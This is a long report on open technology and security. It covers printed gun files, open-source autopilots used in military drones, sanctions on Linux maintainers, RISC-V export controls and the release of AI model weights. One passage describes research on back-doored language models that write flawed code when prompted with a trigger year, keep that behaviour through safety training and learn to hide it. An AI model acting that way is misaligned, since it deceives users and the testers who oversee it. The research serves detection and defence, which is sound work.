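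### Printed guns in crime

The United States has no reliable national count of crimes committed with printed guns. People usually quote figures for ghost guns, which are home-made guns without serial numbers. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Found a Gun It Doesn’t Like* describes them as guns built from prefabricated kits. Police sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to figures that the Supreme Court cited in March 2025 when it upheld a federal rule on the kits. These figures include both printed guns and guns made from kits, so the increase is weak evidence of a rise in printing. A trace request also does not prove that somebody fired the gun, and police may have become better at recognising and reporting ghost guns.

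Police in 20 American cities told Everytown that they had recovered about 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. These figures come from a campaign group and cover only the cities that supplied data, and they are small beside the hundreds of thousands of guns that American police recover every year. A tenfold rise in four years is still a warning, unless better record-keeping explains most of it.

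In October 2019, a gunman in Halle, Germany, killed two people after failing to enter a synagogue. He had several home-made weapons, some with printed parts, and his guns jammed repeatedly. In December 2024, police in Pennsylvania arrested a man for the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and said he was carrying a partly printed pistol. Resistance fighters in Myanmar have used the FGC-9, a carbine designed for people who cannot legally buy gun parts.

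None of these cases shows what would have happened without the files. An American who wants to kill somebody can usually get a factory-made gun, which is often better than a printed one. The files probably add more risk where guns are hard to get, as in Germany, but scarcity also made the files valuable to the fighters in Myanmar.

### How gun files differ from encryption

Wilson's supporters say that a gun defends its owner, just as encryption does, but a gun does so by threatening or injuring somebody else. Strangers who examine a published cipher make its users safer. When strangers improve a gun design, the gun becomes more effective, and the people it might be used against gain nothing comparable to a software patch.

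Gun files are harder to use for harm than most software. PGP is ready to use once downloaded, but a gun file is useless without a printer, materials, ammunition and some skill, and many designs also need metal parts. All-plastic guns tend not to last long. Governments can therefore regulate ammunition, parts and gun-making even if the files circulate freely. New Jersey, for example, bans printing guns without a license. These controls weaken as printers improve and designers find ways around the regulated parts.

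Removal has worked no better for gun files than it did for encryption. The State Department's letter took the Liberator off one website after perhaps 100,000 downloads. The Fifth Circuit's point about permanence is a good reason for caution with unreleased designs, but a poor one for suppressing a file that is already on the Pirate Bay. A ban can still keep new designs off the larger websites and let prosecutors bring charges, but it does much less to stop people who publish under false names from another country. Deterrence Dispensed, the online collective that released the FGC-9, formed in 2019, while Wilson's group was still in court over permission to post its own files.

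## Open-source software in armed forces and war, 2003 to 2026

Unlike the files that Cody Wilson's group designed as weapons, most of the open code that armies use started as something else, such as a compiler, a web server or an autopilot for model aircraft. Freedoms 0 and 1 let an army run and adapt such a program without telling its authors.

### Free software in the Pentagon

In 2002 most of the US Defense Department neither approved nor forbade free software. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the American government, ran a two-week email survey of its use. Its report, *Use of Free and Open-Source Software in the U.S. Department of Defense* (2003), lists 115 programs and 251 examples of their use. The GPL was the only or main licence for 52% of the programs, and BSD, the next most common licence, covered 6%. Most people ran the programs without changing the source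 code, and usually without looking at it.

MITRE then considered what a ban would do, and was surprised by how much the department's security relied on free software. Security accounted for 44 of the examples. Network defenders used OpenBSD, an operating system known for having few flaws, and tools such as Snort, which watches a network for intruders. A ban would take these tools from the defenders but not from attackers. The defenders would also have to wait for a vendor to repair a program during an attack, instead of doing it themselves. Software projects might stop, because so many depended on GCC, the GNU Project's compiler.

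MITRE thought that even the GPL suited secret work, because security units already control what leaves their offices and the license does not require them to share changes they use only internally.

MITRE's counts are a minimum. It recorded nine uses of GCC but thought the true number was hundreds or thousands of times higher. Its predictions about a ban on open-source software are informed guesses, since nobody tried one.

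MITRE also reported that some developers hesitated to tell their superiors about useful free programs because they feared the programs would be called "unapproved". The Department of Defense cleared up this uncertainty in stages. In 2003 its chief information officer put free software under the same rules as other software. *Open Source Software (OSS or FLOSS) and the U.S. Department of Defense* (Wheeler, 2012) explains that free software counts as commercial software, which American agencies must consider before they pay for custom-made software.

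A US Department of Defense memorandum of October 2009 gave several reasons to use open-source software: outsiders continually review the code, the department can change it quickly when threats change, and the department depends less on any one vendor. The memorandum also listed the absence of use restrictions as an advantage, because the department could give a program to new users in any field without negotiating. Hacktivismo and Ehmke wanted licenses to include such restrictions.

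A January 2022 memorandum told the department to adopt existing government or open source software where possible, to buy proprietary software otherwise, and to write its own only as a last resort. It called for careful review of open code because an adversary could slip malicious code into a project the department relies on, and because publishing code could reveal the department's innovations to adversaries.

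By 2024, systems derived from Linux ran on Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites, according to *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS also sees promise for the Pentagon in open AI models. Stallman has long encouraged armies to adopt free software, as the Pentagon has done.

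### ArduPilot and PX4

An autopilot reads a drone's sensors, adjusts its motors many times a second to keep it stable, and can fly it through a list of coordinates, called waypoints, without a pilot. Two of the most widely used autopilots are open source.

ArduPilot began as a hobby project in the basement of Chris Anderson, one of its creators. PX4 came out of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, where a student, Lorenz Meier, wanted to make a small drone fly by computer vision. According to the Dronecode Foundation, which looks after PX4, he began in 2008 and recruited fourteen fellow students, and PX4 followed in 2011.

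ArduPilot is under the GPL and PX4 is under a permissive licence. The difference matters more to arms companies than to armies. A company can sell drones that run a modified PX4 and keep its changes secret. If it sells drones that run a modified ArduPilot, it must provide the source code to its customer, the defence ministry, but not to the public.

ArduPilot's developers voted to stay out of weapons work. Under the project's code of conduct (2018), team members may not knowingly support the weaponisation of systems that use the software. They may not alter the code for that purpose, or design, test or use armed drones that run it. The rule also covers members' work outside the project, and the maintainers can ban anyone who breaks it. ArduPilot's later guidelines for AI coding assistants forbid them to generate code for weaponisation.

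These rules apply only to ArduPilot's developers and not to its users, so it remains free software. The developers have in effect taken Stallman's advice to leave out features they disapprove of. In a thread on the project's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer wrote that people were using ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts and that the team could do little beyond refusing to support or advertise weapons. He added that the team supports search and rescue equipment, which can be hard to tell apart from weapons.

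Other participants disagreed about how bad this was. One disliked ArduPilot's support for dropping bags of flour, because aiming them requires the same calculation as aiming a bomb. He said he was now selective about whom he helped. Another welcomed the software's use in the R18, a Ukrainian bomber drone, to defend civilians.

PX4's founder chose to supply armies and now runs Auterion, which markets drone technology for "kinetic military use" (weapons) to help democracies defend themselves. DroneXL (2026) reports that Auterion has a $50 million Pentagon contract for 33,000 strike kits and a joint venture with a Ukrainian company to mass-produce attack drones. Auterion also won a production order in the Pentagon's first competition for one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets.

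Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones* reports that the Israeli army uses PX4, that the software has turned up in Ukrainian drones, and that modules to run it cost as little as €100. ETH Zurich called the software's use in war regrettable but said it had no legal means of stopping it. Swiss export officials said remote-control tools could at first glance count as open source and so fall outside export controls, but that software usable in war was on the list of goods Switzerland banned from export after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Swissinfo calls this a legal grey area.

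Companies that sell drone hardware can screen their customers. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* rules out sales for weapons or military drones, and any sale to Russia, Belarus or several other embargoed countries. An army can still buy through a middleman if it finds one, whereas anyone can download the open-source autopilot ArduPilot directly.

### The strike on Russian airfields

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia. Its agents smuggled small drones into the country and launched them from hidden compartments in cargo trucks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, identified five target airbases and found damaged or destroyed aircraft at four. The attack on the fifth, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded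 on the way.

Footage released by the SBU suggested that the drones in Operation Spider's Web used ArduPilot. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that the software kept the drones on course when their pilots temporarily lost the signal. According to an analysis in Lawfare, ArduPilot could fly a drone to a preplanned waypoint, where it would go on to the next one or wait for commands. Lawfare found no evidence for claims that the drones were fully autonomous.

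The software's creators had not expected this use. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes Anderson, who commented "Crazy" below footage of the attack. The Verge Today's *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes* quotes Jason Short, another of the creators, who wrote that he had "just wanted to make flying robots".

404 Media reported that the attack had destroyed a third of Russia's strategic long-range bombers. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* attributes a figure of 34% to the SBU and puts the losses at 41 aircraft worth over $7 billion. The SBU had an obvious interest in reporting a high figure. American officials soon told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

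ArduPilot's contribution is hard to judge. It saved the SBU from writing or buying an autopilot, but Lawfare also credits months of planning, technical skill and a good deal of luck. Since the SBU was able to hide drones in trucks across Russia, it could probably have found another autopilot.

### Sanctions and the Linux maintainers

ETH Zurich could not stop armies from using PX4. US economic sanctions have had more effect on the people who write open-source software.

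In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, removed 11 Russians from its list of maintainers, according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*. Maintainers review other people's changes to a part of the kernel and pass on the good ones. Kroah-Hartman gave only "various compliance requirements" as the reason. He said the developers could return if they supplied enough documentation, as Saran (2024) reported in *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change and told anyone who had not heard of the sanctions on Russia to read the news.

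Serge Semin, one of the maintainers removed, wrote to the kernel's mailing list that he had tried hard to get an explanation and failed. Bottomley (2024), another kernel developer, apologised to him in *Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer* and summarised the legal advice. Under that advice, nobody could be a listed maintainer if the US Treasury had sanctioned their employer or a company that owned or controlled it. Semin's employer was on the Treasury's list. Bottomley said that Linux could not ignore American law because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. He hoped that the removals would satisfy the Treasury, so that the project would not also have to delete code the Russians had already contributed.

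Publishing source code usually takes it outside American export control, but sanctions are a separate body of law. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), a guide for developers, warns that many sanctions apply whether or not the technology is public, and that people can break them unknowingly. But most sanctions programmes exempt "informational materials", which appear to include source code.

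According to the guide, if an employee of a sanctioned company sends in an unsolicited patch that fixes a memory bug, a maintainer can evaluate, improve and apply it. But writing back to discuss improvements could count as providing a service to the company. A patch that makes the company's own processor work with the program could be a problem even if nobody asked for it. This is lawyers' cautious reading, since the Treasury has given no clear guidance on open source, and the real limits may be looser.

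The removals did not stop any Russian from using Linux. Semin's employer still had all four freedoms, which do not include a right to be one of a project's maintainers. The Linux project lost a volunteer, and the employer had less influence over the official version. No public evidence suggests that the removals affected Russia's armed forces.

### RISC-V and the limits of export control

Some American lawmakers want similar limits on Chinese participation in RISC-V, an open standard for computer chips. RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, that a processor can perform. Companies usually pay to use an existing set, such as the British company Arm's, but anyone may use RISC-V for free. Researchers at Berkeley, including Krste Asanović and David Patterson, began developing it in 2010.

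A company still has to design or buy the design for a circuit that carries out RISC-V instructions, and then have the chip made, according to Libnanews' *RISC-V*. RISC-V International, which manages the standard, compares it to Ethernet and USB to make the same point, according to HotHardware's *RISC-V Issues Open Standards Warning As US Lawmakers Mull Restrictions*.

The organisation moved its legal seat from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020. Officially, it said it was not responding to any one country or event. Asanović has been more open, saying the move was meant to show neutrality in the technology rivalry between the United States and China, as Feng (2026) reports in *Amid U.S.–China chip rivalry, open-standard designers warn their vision is at risk*.

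In October 2023 lawmakers from both parties urged the Biden administration to act because they were concerned that Beijing was using American companies' openness to catch up in chips and modernise its military, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The next month 17 members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Secretary. Their *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023) describes Western dominance of chip design as a "chokepoint" that American export controls had exploited. The trade newsletter WTTL reported that the lawmakers wanted Americans to obtain an export licence before working with China on RISC-V.

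An export licence could not have kept the standard itself from China, because it was already public and any Chinese engineer could download it. The lawmakers' proposal therefore covered the work that Americans did with Chinese partners. Critics thought this would hurt the United States more than China:

- Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, pointed out that export controls covered advanced AI chips, which typically use instruction sets their makers design in-house. They did not consider RISC-V a threat yet, but thought it could weaken future controls on general-purpose processors.
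- The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that American companies might have to design chips for an American version of RISC-V and a separate version for everyone else, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says* (2024).
- CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* argued against withdrawal and counted 24 premier members of RISC-V International, of which 12 were Chinese and 9 American. If the Americans left, Chinese members would be 12 of the remaining 15.

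Senator Mark Warner proposed a narrower limit. In a letter to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Warner (2025) acknowledged that open science benefits everyone and that the bureau had historically interpreted the EAR as not covering most open source technology. But he objected to Chinese companies on the bureau's Entity List, such as Huawei and Phytium, holding seats on RISC-V International's board. American suppliers generally need a licence to send them controlled technology. Sharing technology with a foreign person can also count as a "deemed export", and Warner asked the bureau to consider using its power over such exports when Americans contribute to projects that listed companies help to govern. He saw the same problem in AI software, including the widely used PyTorch.

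Warner's proposal would reach far beyond chips, since many open projects include Chinese companies as members. It would also weaken the protection that publication gives, because writing code together could be risky even if anyone could download it.

In *Washington's chip reckoning affects Indiana, too*, the Indiana legislator Judy agrees with Warner about listed companies but would require licences for finished high-performance chips because, he writes, "You cannot export-control a specification." This is the stronger proposal, since a chip, unlike a published document, has to cross a border.

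RISC-V has probably helped China. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Feng that it was helping Chinese firms innovate faster, though it did not give them a finished design. Wu Wei, who heads RISC-V's Beijing chapter, told her that many of the Chinese companies involved were immature and disappeared when their funding ran out. But some are succeeding, such as Alibaba, whose chip division launched an advanced RISC-V processor in March 2026.

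### Does openness favour the weaker side?

Supporters of the idea that open source helps the weaker side usually cite the June 2025 strike, in which cheap drones destroyed bombers that Russia would struggle to replace. Ukraine did not have to develop or buy an autopilot. But it still needed explosives, parts and factories, and the Pentagon, the world's richest military customer, was paying for the strike kits from Auterion.

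Rich armies can use the same code and build more with it. The Pentagon's first competition led to orders for 30,000 one-way attack drones at about $150 million, and DroneXL reports a plan for more than 200,000 by 2027 and a drone budget request of $53.6 billion. Weaker armies can't match that scale just by downloading an autopilot. But a free autopilot probably matters less to the Pentagon, which could afford to commission its own.

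If both sides in a war used the same software, it might favour neither, but the evidence of such shared use is anecdotal. IndraStra's *ArduPilot* (2025) says, without proof, that Russia has also used ArduPilot. Swissinfo reports an American warning that Islamic State could put PX4 on its drones, but this does not show that it has. Both armies in Ukraine have also flown large numbers of Chinese camera drones with closed software, so neither needed open-source software to fly drones.

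Openness seems to matter most to users whose suppliers could cut them off. MITRE valued free software because the Pentagon could repair it without a vendor, and the Pentagon still cites independence from vendors as a reason to use it. 鉅亨網's *中國AI晶片自主研發面臨新挑戰*, a Chinese-language financial news report, describes the same motive at a Chinese graphics chip maker. Its engineers said they had moved almost all their new designs to RISC-V because politics might interrupt their licences from Arm. They now offered Arm only to customers abroad. This advantage does not depend on a country's wealth. In chips, China gains more from it than the United States does, because Washington can put pressure on Arm and American suppliers, while Beijing has no comparable hold over the instruction sets that American companies use.

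## AI models from staged release to leaked weights, 2019 to 2024

Programmers write an autopilot line by line, so its source code shows what it does. An AI model gets most of its behaviour from adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write a fairly short program containing millions or billions of weights, and a training process sets them by running the program over large amounts of data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text. Anyone who has the finished weights and the program can run the model.

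As the Stanford computer scientist Chris Ré (2023) wrote in *AI's Linux Moment*, AI has had a strong open-source tradition since the beginning of deep learning, the method of training large networks of weights. Google, for example, published its language model BERT in full in 2018, and other researchers built on it within months. In 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, broke with this tradition, citing safety.

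### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages found by following links that Reddit users had voted up. Given an opening sentence, it could write several plausible paragraphs, although a good result usually took a few tries. It sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

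OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a much smaller version of the model and the code for running it, but withheld the full weights, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news, impersonations and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

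In May OpenAI turned this into a policy of staged release. It would publish successively larger versions, studying the effects of each before releasing the next, while outside researchers examined the biggest models privately.

| Release in 2019 | Number of weights | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Larger versions could help people produce deceptive text |
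| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

(OpenAI first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

According to CSET, many machine learning researchers disliked the decision, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it. François Chollet, who created the AI library Keras, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, took part in a live discussion with OpenAI researchers. According to VentureBeat, she said the decision would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources and do little to stop malicious people, who could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already published.

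Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made the fullest objection in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, which the magazine published. He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anybody from fallout, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. He concluded that society should publicise deceptive technologies rather than suppress them. Zhang also argued that other researchers could not check OpenAI's claims without the model. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise, provided the developer committed to a release date.

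Zhang's argument is fairly strong for fake news, since readers can learn to distrust an unsigned article. It is weaker for spam and harassment, which can do damage even when the victim knows a machine wrote the messages. It does not apply to a model that can help someone break into a computer.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, attacked OpenAI for calling its approach "responsible disclosure", another name for the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. EFF pointed out that no vendor could patch society against fake news and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. It also complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before academics could study it, and had published a list of dangers without seriously assessing them.

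### What the stages taught OpenAI

OpenAI's partners produced some of the missing assessment. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group judged them credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the best GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the largest version at 6.91. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it, OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model.

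To test whether GPT-2 could be misused, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued its training on a smaller set of chosen texts. The fine-tuned model wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The test showed that extremists could use the model this way, but it was not evidence that any had done so.

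Machine-written text proved difficult to detect. OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but its August report had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Such accuracy is needed because, on a site with a million genuine posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would label 10,000 as machine-written. OpenAI published its detector anyway, although this also helped people who wanted to evade it.

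OpenAI made its final release of GPT-2, the largest version, on 5 November 2019, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). By then, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models had already rebuilt that version with about $50,000 worth of computing and published their weights, as Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, had also built a copy and announced that he would release it in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

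OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but admitted that it could not know about every threat. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or potential abusers may have had no use for it yet. The staged release is better evidence about the effect of delay. Withholding the model gave researchers a few months to study it before a comparable one became public, and they would have had less time if the replication had cost less.

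### The LLaMA leak and Meta's change of policy

A developer can stage a release only if it keeps control of what it has not yet released. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Meta gave the weights only to people it had approved, such as academics, officials and members of civil society groups. Soon after it began taking applications, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the models. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

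On 6 June, the American senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse, including spam, fraud, malware and harassment (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023). They objected to the leak and also to Meta's decision to distribute the model in an "unrestrained and permissive" way when, in their view, it could have kept access under central control, VentureBeat reported. Zuckerberg told his staff that Meta remained committed to open science.

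In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence and its use policy, which bans military use. In July 2024 it published its largest model until then, a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. The leak had shown that screening applicants gave Meta little control, but that does not prove the leak caused the change. Zuckerberg gave a commercial reason in a 2024 open letter, writing that Meta did not earn its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue.

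OpenAI considered a release for commercial reasons too. In October 2022 its head, Sam Altman, proposed in an email that the company publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability AI or somebody else did, and thought it would discourage rivals and make it harder for new ones to raise money. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public in 2026 through the lawsuit Musk v. Altman.

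The models in these episodes are weak by the standards of 2026, and publishing weights has become ordinary. By July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI now publish many of the leading open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI helped to write, says that the capabilities of these models are increasingly at the frontier. Staged release has not become standard. *Beyond the Binary* found no common rule for deciding when to publish weights, and proposed a version of staged release in which developers open a model further as they show that doing so is safe.

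### The four freedoms applied to a model

Most of these companies call their models open source, but few of the models would qualify if they were ordinary programs. Considering each freedom separately helps explain why.

**Freedom 0** is the freedom to run the model for any purpose. Anyone with the weights, the program that runs them and a big enough computer can run the model, so a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company. The largest models need costly servers, so this freedom is more useful to companies and governments than to individuals. A licence can still deny it. Use policies like Meta's restrict what people may do with a model, and some terms, such as those of the Canadian company Cohere, forbid commercial use. Llama 2's licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

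**Freedom 1** is the freedom to study the model and change it, and the weights alone allow much of this. Users can fine-tune a model for a new language or task, and researchers can examine its internal workings. Without the data and the training code, they cannot repeat the original training, or repeat it with some of the data removed. If a developer discovers that her dataset contained thousands of stolen medical records, she can remove them and train the model again, but people who downloaded the weights can only try to train the finished model not to repeat the records.

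Freedom 2 is the freedom to pass on copies. The LLaMA leak showed that weights are as easy to copy as any other file, but a business that builds on an unauthorised copy risks a lawsuit. That risk depends on whether copyright covers weights, which Chae and colleagues doubt. If it does not, copyleft would not work for models, because it relies on copyright.

Freedom 3, the freedom to pass on changed versions, is hard to apply to AI models because it is unclear what counts as a changed version. Lawyers have a fairly clear idea of what it means to modify or merge source code. But Chae and colleagues note that a model can be fine-tuned into new models, and that the text it generates can be used to train others. A licence that covers everything "derived" from a model could extend to all of these, and nobody has settled how far it does.

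People disagree most about freedom 1. The GPL defines a program's source code as the preferred form for modifying it. Those who think weights meet this definition point out that even a model's own developers usually adapt it by further training rather than starting again. Their opponents reply that only the developers can start again if they need to.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The argument has been hard to settle because people used the same words for different things. *Open for Business* (2023) found that companies applied "open" to very different offerings, often as an aspiration or as marketing. Some writers accepted the looser usage. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, for instance, calls a model open source if its weights are freely available and modifiable, while acknowledging that some researchers also demand the training data.

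The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. It restates the four freedoms for AI systems and requires a developer to supply three things:

- the weights, under terms that preserve the freedoms;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, under an approved open source licence;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

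The third item, the data rule, requires developers to describe all their training data, including where it came from and how they selected and filtered it, and to say where others can get whatever is publicly available or for sale. They do not have to publish the data, and they may keep back any that they cannot lawfully share. The Initiative reasoned that hospitals cannot publish patients' records, that much text on the web belongs to other people, and that the law on both differs between countries. If the definition required developers to publish all the data, hardly any model trained on such material could be open source.

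When the Initiative tested the definition, Pythia and OLMo, two language models from non-profit research groups, passed. Llama 2 failed, as did models from Microsoft, xAI and the French company Mistral. The Initiative thought BLOOM would probably pass if BigScience changed the model's legal terms, which restrict use. Meta rejected the definition and said there was no single definition of open source AI.

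Other critics thought the data rule was too weak. Bradley Kuhn, by then at the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports free software projects, argued that the public must be able to reproduce how a system was built, and that the definition does not ensure this. Developers of Debian, whose guidelines became the original Open Source Definition, used the term "toxic candy" for models that carry a free licence but were trained on data nobody else can get.

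The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 is a small test of the Initiative's view. OpenAI had not released its dataset and had said little about how it cleaned the data. The students knew that the pages came from links on Reddit, so they collected their own and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. A description can therefore be enough for a skilled person to build something equivalent. But the students could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and their attempts to ask OpenAI failed. Two models with similar scores may also answer a particular question differently, which matters to a person checking for bias or sabotage.

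The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman set up in 1985, took a stricter position. In October 2024 it said it was still working out its criteria, but could not call a machine learning application free unless users had all four freedoms over the training data and the scripts for processing it. It accepted that a developer might have a good moral reason to withhold data, such as medical privacy. The application would still be nonfree, but using it might be excusable for work vital to society, such as diagnosing illness. In January 2025 the Foundation judged that the Llama 3.1 licence was not a free software licence, partly because it restricts what people may do with the model.

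| | Typical open-weight model | Open Source AI Definition | Free Software Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Required | Required |
| Training code | Usually withheld | Required | Required |
| Training data | Usually withheld | Detailed description required | Required |
| Use restrictions | Depends on the licence | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes, rather than passing or failing them, according to how many components their developers have published.

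Stallman's strict standard condemns distributing a nonfree program but not keeping one private. By that standard, OpenAI did nothing wrong in withholding GPT-2, but Meta did wrong by giving millions of people the use of a powerful model under a nonfree licence. Stallman also objects to people doing their computing on a machine that somebody else controls, so his standard does not excuse companies that keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it.

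### Reading code and testing weights

The label also matters for security, because people expect to be able to inspect open source software. Stallman recommends free software to armies partly because they can check it for back doors, which are hidden features that let an outsider in or make a program misbehave on command. A back door in source code is an instruction, such as one to accept any password from a certain address, and a programmer who reads that line knows what it does. A malicious author can disguise the line, but it is still there for a patient reader to find.

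Each number in a model's weights contributes to many behaviours, and nobody chose it for a purpose that a reader could work out. People mostly have to run a model to learn what it does, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

In January 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed that testing can miss harmful behaviour in a model. They trained models to write sound code when the request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who gave only the year 2023 would have seen only the sound code. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better.

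Access to the weights still helps. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work requires it, and that it lets testers attack a model with the same tools a real adversary would use. A few months after its first experiment, Anthropic reported that a simple test of a model's internal activity could detect when one of these back-doored models was about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted the back doors themselves, and one planted by somebody trying to defeat such tests might be harder to catch.

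Training data would help in another way, since an auditor could search it for planted examples. The Open Source AI Definition does not guarantee access to the data, and a dishonest developer could leave the examples out of her description or a published dataset. With ordinary software, a user can sometimes compile the published source code and check that the result is identical to the program she was given. The equivalent check for a model is to train it again, which cost about $50,000 for GPT-2 and would cost far more for a leading model of 2026. The weights would normally not match exactly, because training involves chance, so a small difference would not prove tampering.

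An army that downloads an open-weight model can run it offline and keep its own secrets from the developer, but must rely mainly on testing to find out what the developer taught the model.

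## The case for and against publishing model weights, 2017 to 2026

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 based on a guess about misuse, and most of its critics were also guessing. A few researchers were trying to work out more carefully when openness in AI helps and when it hurts. They wrote mainly about source code and scientific papers, because nobody had yet published the weights of a powerful model. The same arguments returned in July 2026 in a dispute over weights. More than 270 companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, but Anthropic did not.

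### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

In 2017 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked what would happen if AI developers promptly published all their source code, algorithms and ideas. He expected mostly good short-term results, because software costs almost nothing to copy and more people would benefit from it. He made an exception for programs with a single dangerous purpose. Publishing the code for autonomous weapons seemed undesirable to him, and he had heard nobody call for it. But most AI research yields general methods that people can apply to almost anything, so a developer can seldom hold back only the dangerous part.

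His doubts concerned the long term, when somebody might build AI that far outperforms people. He saw two difficulties. The control problem is to make such a system do what its designers intend. The political problem is to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

Bostrom thought openness would make the control problem worse, because no developer can get far ahead if all of them have the same algorithms. Suppose a leading developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test a mechanism that keeps it under control. A developer with a year's lead can take that time, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a less careful rival. A safety mechanism that makes the system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one of them will skip the precaution.

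Openness helps with part of the political problem, because it makes it harder for one company or a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". But Bostrom points out that sharing algorithms does not make everybody equal, because computing power would then matter more, and the rich and powerful can buy it.

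Bostrom also argued that it could be dangerous for many independent actors to hold powerful technology. If engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap while protecting against it stays prohibitively expensive, somebody will probably release it eventually, by accident, in war or as blackmail, and each additional person able to do so makes that more likely. He doubted that many AI systems would keep each other in check, as defenders of openness sometimes argue, because systems built from the same published template might all have the same flaw.

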